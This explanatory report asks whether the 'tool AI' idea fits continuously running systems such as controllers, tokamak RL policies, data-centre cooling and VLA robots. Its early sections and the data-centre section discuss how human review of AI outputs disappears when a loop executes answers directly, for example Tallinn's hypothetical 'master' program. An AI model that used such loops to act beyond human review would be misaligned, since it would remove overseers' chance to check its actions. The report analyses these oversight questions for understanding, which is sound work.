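# Robots, Control Systems and Streaming AI Models That Run Continuously: Does the Idea of a Query-Driven Tool Apply?

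## What is a query-driven tool, and which AI systems run without queries?

A query-driven tool is a program that does nothing until a person asks it something, then works out an answer, shows it and stops. Route planners, search engines and most chatbots are examples. Writers on AI safety call a related idea "tool AI". The idea is appealing because if a program only produces information, a person decides what happens next and can reject bad advice.

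Many AI systems run without queries. A robot arm on a sorting line, a voice assistant in mid-conversation and a model processing video from a kitchen camera all take in a stream, which is a sequence of inputs that keeps arriving whether or not anyone has asked for anything. They respond to the inputs as they arrive. Whether the case for tools also applies to these systems depends on what makes something a tool.

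### Karnofsky's Google Maps

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to pursue its own goals and that wanted to find out how to make those goals harmless. Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, why a computer that can calculate what the world would look like after different actions shouldn't just report the results instead of acting on them.

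The record of their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), starts with a phone call on 10 May and continues by email into June, and the idea gets more definite along the way. On 13 May Karnofsky's whole program was two lines long: predict the outcome of a hypothetical action, then print the prediction. Two days later he brought in Google Maps. The user names a destination, the software returns directions with a map, and a user who dislikes the route can add a constraint and get another one. Nothing else happens. Google Maps "doesn't drive your car", he wrote, unless you somehow hook the car up to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. (Self-driving taxis, which plan a route and then drive it, have since shown that plenty of reasonable people find it tempting.)

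On 18 May he wrote the idea out as pseudocode, a half-formal sketch of a program. Simplified, it goes like this:

```
goal = interpret(user_input)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = evaluate(outcome, goal)
    keep the action with the highest score so far
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a measure of how good an outcome is. The loop then predicts the outcome of each action without carrying it out, scores that outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score. The last line opens a display that breaks that action into parts and shows its predicted effects at different times. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the program runs.

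*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2012, describes both tools and agents as working in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably bring about and which other actions scored well, whereas an agent executes A. In the pseudocode above, an agent would have `execute` instead of `report` on the last line. Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software, so they can usually choose the reporting version, and that there is no reason to expect trickery from a program that only displays its scores. Other writers have disputed this at length, but the definition is still in use. LessWrong, a forum where much of that dispute took place, explains tool AI with the example of Google Maps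 plotting a route and leaving the driving to the user.

### Waiting is a separate property

Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent only by whether it displays its result or acts on it. His pseudocode for the two is identical until the last line. The pseudocode begins with a user's input, and Google Maps sits idle between requests, but his distinction doesn't depend on either fact.

It's easy to find systems with one property and not the other. A lift waits for somebody to press a button, but it then executes the request by carrying that person upstairs. *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990), a paper about software for designing complex control systems, uses an early warning system as its running example. The system takes measurements from a sensor, compares them with an upper and a lower limit, and warns the operator when a value goes out of range. Nobody asks for the individual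 comparisons, and the system only produces information, which the operator can act on or ignore. It therefore seems to be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, though not a query-driven one.

Later descriptions tend to treat the two properties as one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which mainly argues that tools will lose out to agents, describes people who train an AI, ask it many questions, review the answers and carry them out themselves. Grouping these features is natural because the software Karnofsky had in mind (Google Search, the chess program Rybka) has all of them, but a system can have some without the others.

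In 2011, Tallinn imagined somebody attaching a small "master" program to Karnofsky's predictor that would repeatedly put questions to it and carry out the answers. In his example, the program asks which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The predictor still only answers questions, and each answer still ends a calculation, but no person reads the answers. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn also suggested that competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't think it mattered much.

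A call is one run of a program or model, whoever or whatever triggers it. A query is a call that a person makes as a separate request, and the run ends with the answer. This report needs both words because the master program makes thousands of calls, none of which is a query.

### What a query does

A request for a route does more than start a calculation. The five functions listed below are this reference's own analysis and don't come from Karnofsky or Tallinn. Suppose a driver types in the address of a railway station.

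1. The query starts the work. Until the driver presses the button, the planner isn't looking for a way to the station.
2. It sets the task. The destination, and any wish to avoid toll roads, come from the driver there and then.
3. It ends the work. Once the route is on the screen the search is over, and nobody has to go and stop the program.
4. It lets a person read the result before it has effects. The driver may know that a bridge on the route is closed, and ignore the advice.
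5. It clears the system's memory. The next request can start from scratch.

Clearing the memory is the least strict of these conditions. Real map services keep a history, and a chatbot carries the earlier part of a conversation into each new answer. But a route planner doesn't need yesterday's request to answer today's, and wiping it in between wouldn't make the routes worse. Karnofsky's definition depends on a person reading the result before any action is taken. Software like Google Maps meets the other conditions by default, which may be why nobody in the 2011 exchange listed them.

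Many cars have a lane-keeping system, which steers to hold the car between the painted lines. The driver switches it on once. From then on, a camera films the road, and the software finds the lines, estimates how far the car has strayed from the middle and sends a small correction to the steering, many times a second.

In a lane-keeping system, a clock rather than a person starts each steering correction. Engineers set the task long before the drive, and the driver chooses only whether to use the system. No correction finishes the task, because the car immediately starts to drift again. The wheel turns before anyone could read the command, so the driver discovers a bad command by feeling its effect. The software also has to carry its estimate of the lane lines' position forward from one moment to the next, because paint wears off and shadows fall across it.

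A driver who switches the system on starts the work and, in a loose sense, chooses the task, so one could call this the query and the whole drive the answer. But this answer moves a car for two hours, and nobody can inspect any part of it before that part happens. The driver therefore has none of the protection that a route on a screen gives.

### Streams, loops and latency

Computer scientists called this kind of system reactive well before the argument about tool AI. In a textbook on proving programs correct, Manna and Pnueli define a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment, rather than computing a final value and terminating. Their examples include air traffic control and the programs that run a train. The difference changes what it means for a program to be correct. Harel and colleagues point out that listing which output follows from which inputs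 does not adequately describe a reactive system, and that a designer has to specify how inputs and outputs relate over time. Judging a steering correction of one degree to the left, unlike judging a route on a map, requires knowing where the car was a moment ago and what the next few corrections will be.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, draw a similar distinction. A payroll program runs once and then stays inactive until it is called again. They put the ordinary spell checker in a word processor in the same class, but say that a spell checker that did the same job by watching the typing and correcting it on the fly "might well be an agent". Under their definition, an agent has to keep running over time, and its actions have to affect what it senses later, which a payroll program's output normally doesn't. A thermostat meets both conditions, so they accept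 it as an agent, though an extremely simple one. Karnofsky used the word for a system that acts in order to maximise something, so a machine may be an agent under one definition but not the other.

In systems that act, a control loop is a cycle of measuring, computing and acting that repeats at a fixed rate. Each pass is a control step, so a loop that runs 50 times a second has control steps of 20 milliseconds. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It may be a line of arithmetic in a simple controller, and it is often a neural network in a modern robot.

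Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the output that depends on it. In a route planner it is mostly a nuisance, because the roads don't change while the driver waits two seconds. On a stream it causes errors. A car at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) travels 60 centimetres in one 20-millisecond control step. If the software takes 100 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a steering command, the car travels for five control steps, or three metres, before the command is ready.

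The tool sketch doesn't cover this problem, because the data set D stays fixed during the calculation. Karnofsky did consider data collection, in reply to people who feared that a tool might do something dangerous to get data. He rejected that objection. He would have allowed a tool a small, predetermined set of safe actions for fetching more data, and he thought people could relax their review of its proposals for further collection once experience showed that it worked as intended. A lane-keeping system receives new data constantly without having to fetch it, and some of that data depends on how the system has just steered. Its designers can freeze a snapshot of the road for each calculation, but the snapshot is out of date by the time the calculation ends.

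### Three families of continuous systems

Controllers and robots act on physical things. The simplest controllers keep a quantity at a setpoint, a value someone has set, such as 20 degrees in a living room or a certain pressure in a chemical plant. A robot with a learned policy runs a similar control loop, but takes in camera images and joint positions and sends out motor commands.

Live voice models take in sound from a microphone and produce speech during a conversation. Some, called full-duplex models, can listen and talk at the same time. The speaker doesn't press a key to mark the end of a question, so the system has to determine when to start talking. Speech also makes it harder to distinguish displaying an answer from acting. Karnofsky's example of software in "agent mode" was Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, playing *Jeopardy!*. His tool version of Watson would show its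 candidate answers and their scores without speaking them.

Models that watch video comment on frames from a camera or screen. A user may say "tell me when the water boils" and then hear nothing for eight minutes. The model looks like a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it produces only words, which the user is free to ignore, although nobody is asking it anything when it speaks.

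## Is a control loop only a fast series of queries?

There is a decent case that it is. A digital controller is a short program that runs over and over, and one for heating a room can be as simple as this:

```
every second:
    temperature = read_sensor()
    heating = controller(temperature)
    set_valve(heating)
```

The third line contains an ordinary function. The loop passes it a measurement, and it returns an action and does nothing more until the next second. A caretaker could use the same function through a web page by typing in 18 °C and reading "20%", then turn the valve by hand or decide that the number looks wrong. Robot policies have this form too, and some live voice models receive sound as a series of 200-millisecond requests. If a program that answers one such request is a tool, it seems odd that answering the next one promptly should make it something else.

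This is right about the function, but the caretaker's version and the loop differ in the lines around it. In the loop, a clock calls the function, so answers keep coming without anyone making a query. The last line sends each answer to the valve, where it takes effect before anyone could read it. Most real controllers also store a few numbers from each call for use in the next, which the sketch leaves out.

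### Feedback and the PID formula

A controller works by feedback, meaning its output changes what it measures next. Opening the valve warms the room, so the sensor gives a higher reading and the next call returns a smaller opening. A route planner has hardly any feedback, since suggesting a route doesn't change where the station is.

Feedback makes a single bad answer matter less. If one call returns 30% instead of the correct 20%, the room ends up a fraction of a degree too warm and later calls compensate. But feedback can also amplify the effect of a consistent fault. If an electrician wires the valve the wrong way round, a cold room gets less heat, which makes it colder, which cuts the heat again. Someone reading the answers one at a time would probably worry about the odd 30% and miss the wiring fault, because each answer is reasonable for its measurement.

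The usual formula for turning measurements into actions is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here *e* is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement), *u* is the controller's output, and the three *K*s are constants that an engineer chooses. The first term depends on the current error, the second on the error added up over time, and the third on how fast the error is changing.

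Suppose somebody has opened a window and the room has been 2 °C below its setpoint for 10 minutes. *K<sub>p</sub>* is 10% of full heating per °C, and *K<sub>i</sub>* is 1% per °C-minute. The proportional term gives 10 × 2 = 20%. The error has added up to 2 °C × 10 minutes = 20 °C-minutes, so the integral term gives another 20%. The error isn't changing, so the derivative term is zero, and the controller sets the heating to 40%.

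Suppose the controller's memory is cleared before every call, which would not harm a route planner. The integral then never covers more than one second, which adds only about 0.03%, so the heating stays at 20%. If 20% only just replaces the heat that escapes through the window, the room stays 2 °C too cold for as long as the window is open, and every call returns the same answer. The controller also loses its derivative term, because it can't calculate a rate of change from a single reading.

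Simulations by Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, show the same thing in a much faster system. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The researchers wanted to keep the plasma at a chosen height. One controller computed its command only from the plasma's present height and speed. It left a large offset and never settled, meaning it never stayed within 5 millimetres of the target for 20 milliseconds. When the researchers also gave it the accumulated error, it settled after 79 milliseconds. They trained another controller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to raise a numerical score. This controller settled without the accumulated error, so some controllers can evidently manage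 without memory, but adding the accumulated error cut its time-weighted error by more than three quarters.

The memory can be tiny. EXL-50U is a tokamak that belongs to the Chinese company ENN, and the PID program that normally runs there computes only the change in its command at each step *k*:

$$\Delta u_k = K_p(e_k - e_{k-1}) + K_i\,e_k\,\Delta t + \frac{K_d}{\Delta t}(e_k - 2e_{k-1} + e_{k-2})$$

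The program then adds this change to the previous command or subtracts it, depending on the polarity of the magnetic coil. It has to keep the last command and the last two errors from one call to the next.

Memory can also cause a fault called integral windup. A heater can't give more than 100%, but the integral keeps growing as long as the room is below its setpoint. Suppose the window stays open for hours, and the sum has reached 300 °C-minutes by the time somebody has shut it and the room is back at its setpoint. The integral term is now 300%. The room overshoots to 4 °C too warm, where the proportional term contributes −40%, but the total is still 260%, so the heater keeps running at full power. At that temperature the sum shrinks by 4 °C-minutes each minute, so the output takes 40 minutes to drop below 100%.

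Engineers commonly prevent windup by freezing the sum while the heater, motor or coil is at its limit. When windup does occur, someone reviewing the loop call by call would find a room 4 °C too hot and an instruction to heat it as hard as possible, and would need the history of the last several hours to understand why.

### Reading 1.44 million answers

A robot whose loop runs 50 times a second makes 1.44 million calls in an eight-hour shift (50 × 3,600 × 8). A person who needed 2 seconds to read each call would take 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, to read them all.

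Hiring more readers would allow every call to be answered but would not reduce the delay. A hundred people who each took every hundredth call could keep pace with the robot, but each command would still reach the motors 2 seconds, or 100 control steps, after the measurement it was based on. In those 2 seconds, the car from the previous section, moving at 30 metres a second, would travel 60 metres.

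A loop can tolerate such a delay if the thing it controls changes little in the meantime. The heating loop above runs every second, but a room's temperature changes so slowly that the loop could wait several minutes for someone's approval and hardly anyone would notice. Engineers normally match a loop's speed to the speed of the process it controls, so nobody usually has time to read a fast loop's commands before they are carried out. Two DeepMind projects, one very fast and one very slow, illustrate the difference.

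### A tokamak controller at 10,000 steps a second

Physicists like to stretch a plasma vertically because it then holds its heat better, but a stretched plasma is unstable. Any small shift up or down grows exponentially unless magnetic coils correct it. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled such plasmas on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. In one experiment the instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected shift would have more than tripled within a millisecond.

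The researchers first set targets, such as a certain electric current in the plasma and 32 points outlining its edge. They combined these into a reward, a score for each time step. A learning algorithm then ran a network on a simulated tokamak and adjusted it to raise the score, usually for one to three days. The researchers compiled the network and a table of targets for every moment of the experiment into a program, which they ran on the real machine without further tuning.

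A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. From then on, the network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils every 100 microseconds. Signal processing and logging took half of each cycle, leaving 50 microseconds for the network.

In the first full test, the researchers aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of the target and the edge within 2 centimetres. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. With small changes to the reward, the same method produced several unusual plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas ("droplets") in the vessel for the full 200-millisecond attempt. But some quantities settled slightly off target and stayed there.

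Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trace this kind of error to the missing integral. The 2022 network's commands depend only on its current inputs, so it can't add up past errors. It is about as close as a working controller gets to the memoryless function on the caretaker's web page. A network with its own memory might have fixed the problem, but the researchers thought it would be more likely to overfit to the simulator. Instead, they had the surrounding program compute the average error in the plasma current since the start and pass it to the network as an extra input. In simulation, this considerably reduced the steady error in the current but slightly increased errors in the plasma's shape. The network still keeps nothing between calls, but the surrounding program now keeps a record of past error, so a control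 loop can have memory even when the model inside it has none.

A whole tokamak experiment could be treated as one query. Much like someone using a query-driven tool, physicists choose the targets, the run ends by itself after a second or two, and they study the recordings before planning another. But every command acts on the plasma before anyone opens the recordings, whereas a person can read the answer to a query before it has any effect. Reading the 10,000 to 20,000 control steps in a run at 2 seconds each would take between five and a half and eleven hours.

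Researchers have since put learned controllers on other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025) describes a network that issues commands every 250 microseconds on DIII-D, an American machine. It replaces the ordinary shape controller, and the control system can switch it on mid-discharge, so the researchers could test it during the last part of other teams' experiments. In one discharge an early version ran for 3 seconds, although no training episode had lasted more than 1 second. Later versions kept the plasma's outline within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre, but the height of the X-point, a place where the magnetic field lines cross, was typically off by about 4 centimetres.

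Xing and colleagues' learned controller took over control of the plasma's height in more than ten discharges on EXL-50U. For seven of these, the researchers compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the learned controller. Both controllers usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because PID always went first.

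In one discharge, the plasma current began to ramp down after 100 milliseconds, which made the plasma behave differently from the model used in training. For the next 100 milliseconds, the plasma drifted and oscillated while the same network controlled it. Then the preset window ended and the ordinary controller resumed. No operator could have noticed the problem, thought about it and intervened before then.

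Larger machines may also use AI control. Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025). Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and intends to let AI guide its control system.

### Cooling a data centre every five minutes

Data centres change far more slowly than plasmas. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records of temperatures, power and pump speeds from Google's buildings. One set of networks predicted how efficiently a building would use energy. Two more sets predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the building within its operating limits. In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy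 used for cooling by 40%.

At this stage the system was a very good example of Karnofsky's idea of a tool. It made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

Google then changed the last step from reporting to executing, and announced the change in August 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and selects the combination that uses the least energy within a set of constraints. It then sends the instructions to the plant, which carries them out.

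Several constraints replaced the managers' approval. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits the operators set. The local control system then checks the instructions again before executing them, a step engineers call a safety filter. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Operators can switch the plant from AI control back to its ordinary rules at any time, and the switch happens automatically if the system violates a safety constraint.

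Direct control saved 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, as the training data grew. These savings were measured differently from the earlier 40%, so the lower figures don't show that removing the managers made the cooling worse. The 2016 figure comes from switching recommendations on and off at a live site, while the 2018 figures compare energy per unit of cooling with past performance, under the narrower limits. All of these numbers come from the company itself.

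The five-minute cycle left time for review. It produced 288 sets of instructions a day, so a person who spent a minute on each would need 4.8 hours. That would be tedious but possible over three shifts, and managers had already been doing something like it. Gamble and Gao say that the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision" and wanted to know whether the savings were possible without it. People in the data centres could approve each command and stopped doing so because it was too much work, whereas on TCV the physics made such approval impossible.

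Tallinn had expected competition between developers to eliminate this kind of waiting. In this case, the complaint about workload came from the operators, whose judgement was supposed to make the tool safe. It is hard to tell how much protection was lost when their approval was no longer required, because Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators had rejected recommendations. One operator told them he was amazed to see the system save energy by taking advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than normal. When the system only made recommendations, someone would have read that idea before the plant tried it.

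Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, it samples 100,000 possible actions and discards those it predicts will break a constraint. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tries another to gather data. It used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and that the system returns control to the building's ordinary rules when no available action is safe.

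Luo and colleagues still call the algorithm's outputs "recommendations", but the building management system receives them and can modify an unsafe one before passing it to the equipment. Most of these outputs are setpoints, such as a temperature for the chilled water, and fast conventional control loops keep the equipment at them. A building manager could approve a new setpoint every five minutes without slowing those loops, just as a person can set a thermostat to 20 °C and leave the valve to the controller.

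## How does a robot keep moving while its model is still computing?

The neural network on the TCV tokamak was small enough to produce each command within the 50 microseconds allowed. Robots that follow spoken or written instructions use far larger models, which often take between 30 and 400 milliseconds per call. Many of these robots need a new motor command every 20 milliseconds. If each call returned a single command, a robot arm would move in small twitches, perhaps three or four a second.

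### From a sentence to motor commands

The model in such a robot is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints and a sentence, and outputs motor commands. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the humanoid robot Apollo 2 is given the sentence "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

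The model needs the joint positions because images can be ambiguous. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wrist camera that faces a blank wall and records the same image for many different arm positions.

Many VLAs have two parts. A large vision-language model, similar to the ones behind chatbots that accept pictures, processes the images and the sentence. A smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them over several rounds until they describe a movement, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) explains that the large model runs once per call and the action expert reuses that model's output in every round.

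### Chunks, pauses and overlaps

Developers compensate for the slow calls by having the model plan further ahead. In one call, the model produces an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. SmolVLA, a small VLA that anyone can download, can produce chunks of 50 actions, enough for one second of motion at 50 actions a second.

The simplest way to use chunks is synchronous execution. The robot takes a snapshot of its surroundings, stands still while the model computes a chunk, carries out the chunk and repeats the cycle. (Some robots repeat their last action instead of standing still, according to *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026).) The pauses waste time, but the bigger problem is that the robot can't respond to anything new between them. Suppose a call takes 150 milliseconds and somebody moves the watering can just after the snapshot. The robot waits 150 milliseconds for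 the chunk, spends a second reaching for the can's old position and waits another 150 milliseconds for the next chunk, so it takes 1.3 seconds to respond.

In asynchronous execution, the robot carries out the old chunk while the model computes the next one. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which one part of the software calls the model and another sends commands to the motors. Simplified, it looks like this:

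```
as often as the model can manage:
    snapshot = cameras() + joint_positions()
    chunk = model(snapshot, "put the watering can into the green bin")
    queue = chunk, minus the actions whose time has passed

every 20 milliseconds:
    send the next action in the queue to the motors
```

The lower loop doesn't wait for the upper one. If the upper loop runs continuously, the robot can take up to about 300 milliseconds to respond to the moved can, because the current call must finish before the next one can start from a new snapshot. Tang and colleagues report that their version of asynchronous execution cut reaction times by a factor of up to 11.8.

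*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives a small example of how a robot switches from one chunk of actions to the next. Each chunk has 12 actions, and the model takes four control steps to compute one. The model starts from a snapshot taken at step 5, so the new chunk covers steps 5 to 16. While the model computes, the robot carries out actions 5 to 8 from the old chunk. It then skips the new chunk's first four actions, which are out of date, and carries out actions 9 to 16. By step 16, the robot is acting on a snapshot that is 11 steps old.

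A synchronous robot is fairly close to a query-driven tool. When a model call ends, the next second of motion is a list of numbers that the robot hasn't yet acted on. An engineer could make the robot wait at that point until someone had watched a simulation of the movement and approved it. This would be very slow, but it would work for an arm that sorts objects on a table. Asynchronous execution removes this chance for review, though its designers only wanted to stop the robot from waiting for its model.

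### How old is the information?

Engineers measure the problem by the inference delay, which is the number of control steps that pass during a call:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

Here *δ* is the time the call takes, including any network delay, *Δt* is the length of a control step, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists expected delays for a VLA called π0 at 50 control steps a second, so *Δt* is 20 milliseconds.

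If the model runs on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with no network in between, a call takes 31.1 milliseconds. Dividing by 20 gives 1.56, so *d* = 1. If the model runs in a data centre that the robot reaches through a 4G connection and a slow cloud link, a call takes 273.4 milliseconds, which gives 13.67, so *d* = 13. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels about 1.6 centimetres on old information during the first call and about 14 centimetres during the second, which is enough to miss a mug completely.

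Other researchers estimated these latencies from the speed of the hardware, and real calls can take much longer. When Agouzoul timed SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, an older card, a call took 405 milliseconds. At 50 steps a second, that makes *d* = 20, with no network involved. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 206 milliseconds for SmolVLA and 150 for π0.5, a successor to π0. It also rounds delays up instead of down, which would turn 1 and 13 into 2 and 14.

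The delay also varies from call to call, for instance because the network is busy. If the queue runs empty before the next chunk arrives, the controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* pauses the robot until it receives a usable one. Committing the robot to more actions from each chunk makes such pauses less likely but slows the robot's response to anything new.

### Four remedies

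In naive asynchronous execution, the simplest form, the robot switches to each new chunk as soon as it arrives. This can go wrong even when both chunks are good. Suppose the old chunk takes an arm round the left side of a vase and the new one takes it round the right. If the robot switches halfway, the arm jerks sideways or hits the vase.

Real-time chunking (RTC) makes consecutive chunks of actions fit together. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot carries out the next *d* actions of the old one. RTC treats those actions as the fixed beginning of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest to match, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture. If the arm has started to go left round the vase, the new chunk should continue to the left.

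RTC works with an already trained model, but it adds a calculation to every round of correction. Agouzoul found that this made SmolVLA's calls 16% longer. *Same Path, Less Time* reports a 79% increase for π0.5, which raised the delay from three 50-millisecond steps to six. In that case RTC made the movement smoother but the information behind it twice as old.

Training with simulated delay has the same aim but doesn't make each call to the model take longer. The developers give the model the first few actions of a recorded demonstration and train it to produce only the ones that follow. They vary the number of given actions at random so that the model trains on different delays. On the robot, the model continues from the actions already under way.

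VLASH deals with the robot's outdated position. The software already has the actions that the robot will carry out during the call, so it can add them to the current position:

$$s_3 = s_1 + a_1 + a_2$$

If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and the two remaining actions will each move it another centimetre, the model receives a position of 12 centimetres. Engineers call this rolling the state forward. Tang and colleagues found that VLAs made too little use of the position for this to work without further training. They therefore trained the model on examples that paired one image with several later positions and the right actions for each. Because the image alone was no longer enough to predict the action, the model had to use the position too. With VLASH, a robot running π0.5 kept up ping-pong rallies with people.

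Rolling the state forward predicts only the robot's own body, because the software has no list of other people's upcoming actions. If someone takes the watering can away while the model is computing, its input image still shows the can on the table. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the camera image.

A2C2, the last of the four methods, adds a small second network that runs at every control step. It takes the newest image and the next action in the chunk, and outputs a small correction to that action. This restores much of the feedback that an ordinary control loop has. On Agouzoul's RTX 3090, the network took about 7 milliseconds to run, which fits within a 20-millisecond step.

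### Comparing the remedies

The results for these methods are hard to compare because they come from tests with different models, tasks and software. Agouzoul put all four methods into the same software and tested them in two simulated settings.

The first was Kinetix, a set of fast physics tasks in two dimensions. Agouzoul used 10 of them, with 2,048 attempts at each task for every setting. The policy was a tiny network of about 310,000 parameters. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, naive execution succeeded in less than 40% of attempts, whereas A2C2 succeeded in more than 90%. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, RTC was hardly better than naive execution. VLASH had to be trained for the right range of delays. Compared with training for delays of up to four steps, training for up to 15 raised the success rate at delays of six steps or more, but lowered it by nearly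 10 percentage points at short delays.

The second setting was LIBERO, in which SmolVLA controls a simulated robot arm. Agouzoul tested 40 tasks with 10 attempts each. The approximate average success rates were:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive execution | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Simulated delay, trained for up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Simulated delay, trained for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
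| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH result on LIBERO is probably too high. The software could predict the robot's position on Kinetix by adding up the planned actions, but not on LIBERO, where the actions are speeds and the state is a position. Following the VLASH developers' own code, Agouzoul instead used the true future positions from the recorded demonstrations, which a real robot wouldn't have, and therefore treats the VLASH figures as an upper limit. A similar shortcut on Kinetix gave nearly the same results as ordinary VLASH. This is some evidence that the shortcut didn't inflate the LIBERO figures much, though the two settings are very different.

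A2C2's 2-point lead over VLASH at the longest delay could easily be due to chance in 400 attempts, but its lead over RTC and simulated delay is much too large for chance to explain. However, the LIBERO tests may have favoured A2C2. The robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk before starting the next, which took a second, and only A2C2 used new images during that time. The difference might be smaller for a robot that replaced its chunks more often. All the tests used a fixed delay, and none used a physical robot.

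With a delay of 20 steps, no method came near the 75% that RTC reached without delay, which is a good reason to make the calls themselves faster. *FlashVLA* (2026) reports that producing the actions takes 75% of π0.5's computing time. Its method spreads that work over successive calls and controls a robot smoothly at 30 steps a second or more on a single graphics processor.

### A slow model with a fast one

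Another solution is to give the robot two models that run at different speeds, as the American company Figure does in its humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix* describes a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, called System 2, that runs seven to nine times a second. It turns the images and the instruction into a list of numbers that represents what the robot should be doing, and stores the list in shared memory. A much smaller network, System 1, reads the latest list along with the newest image and sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second.

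System 1 therefore issues between 22 and 29 sets of commands for every update from System 2. The list from System 2 is always slightly out of date, but System 1 can still respond if, for example, another robot moves the object it is reaching for. Figure prepared the models for this by building the same time difference into their training, a method similar to training with simulated delay.

A year later, Figure added a third layer, a network called System 0, which it described in *Introducing Helix 02*. System 1 sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and System 0 turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, a task of 61 actions such as picking up a cup or closing a drawer. At those rates, System 1 produced about 48,000 sets of targets and System 0 about 240,000 sets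 of commands. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure didn't disclose an error rate or how many attempts the video took.

Figure did report a success rate for Helix 2.5, which it presented in September 2026. The company tested how well robots could tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that had supplied no training data. The robots completed 56% of the tasks, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, which notes that these are company figures without independent review. A robot had to finish the whole task to succeed, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

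Google DeepMind first divided the work between a data centre and the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a large model in the cloud that responds in under 160 milliseconds and a small decoder on the robot that turns its output into actions. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, or 12 control steps, but it produces actions in chunks of several at a time, so the robot can still move at 50 steps a second.

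The later versions add a slower model above the VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that processes continuous video, plans the steps of a task and calls a VLA to carry out each one. It can plan the next step while the robot is moving. Google DeepMind also offers a VLA that runs on the robot itself, for places where a network connection would be too slow or doesn't exist.

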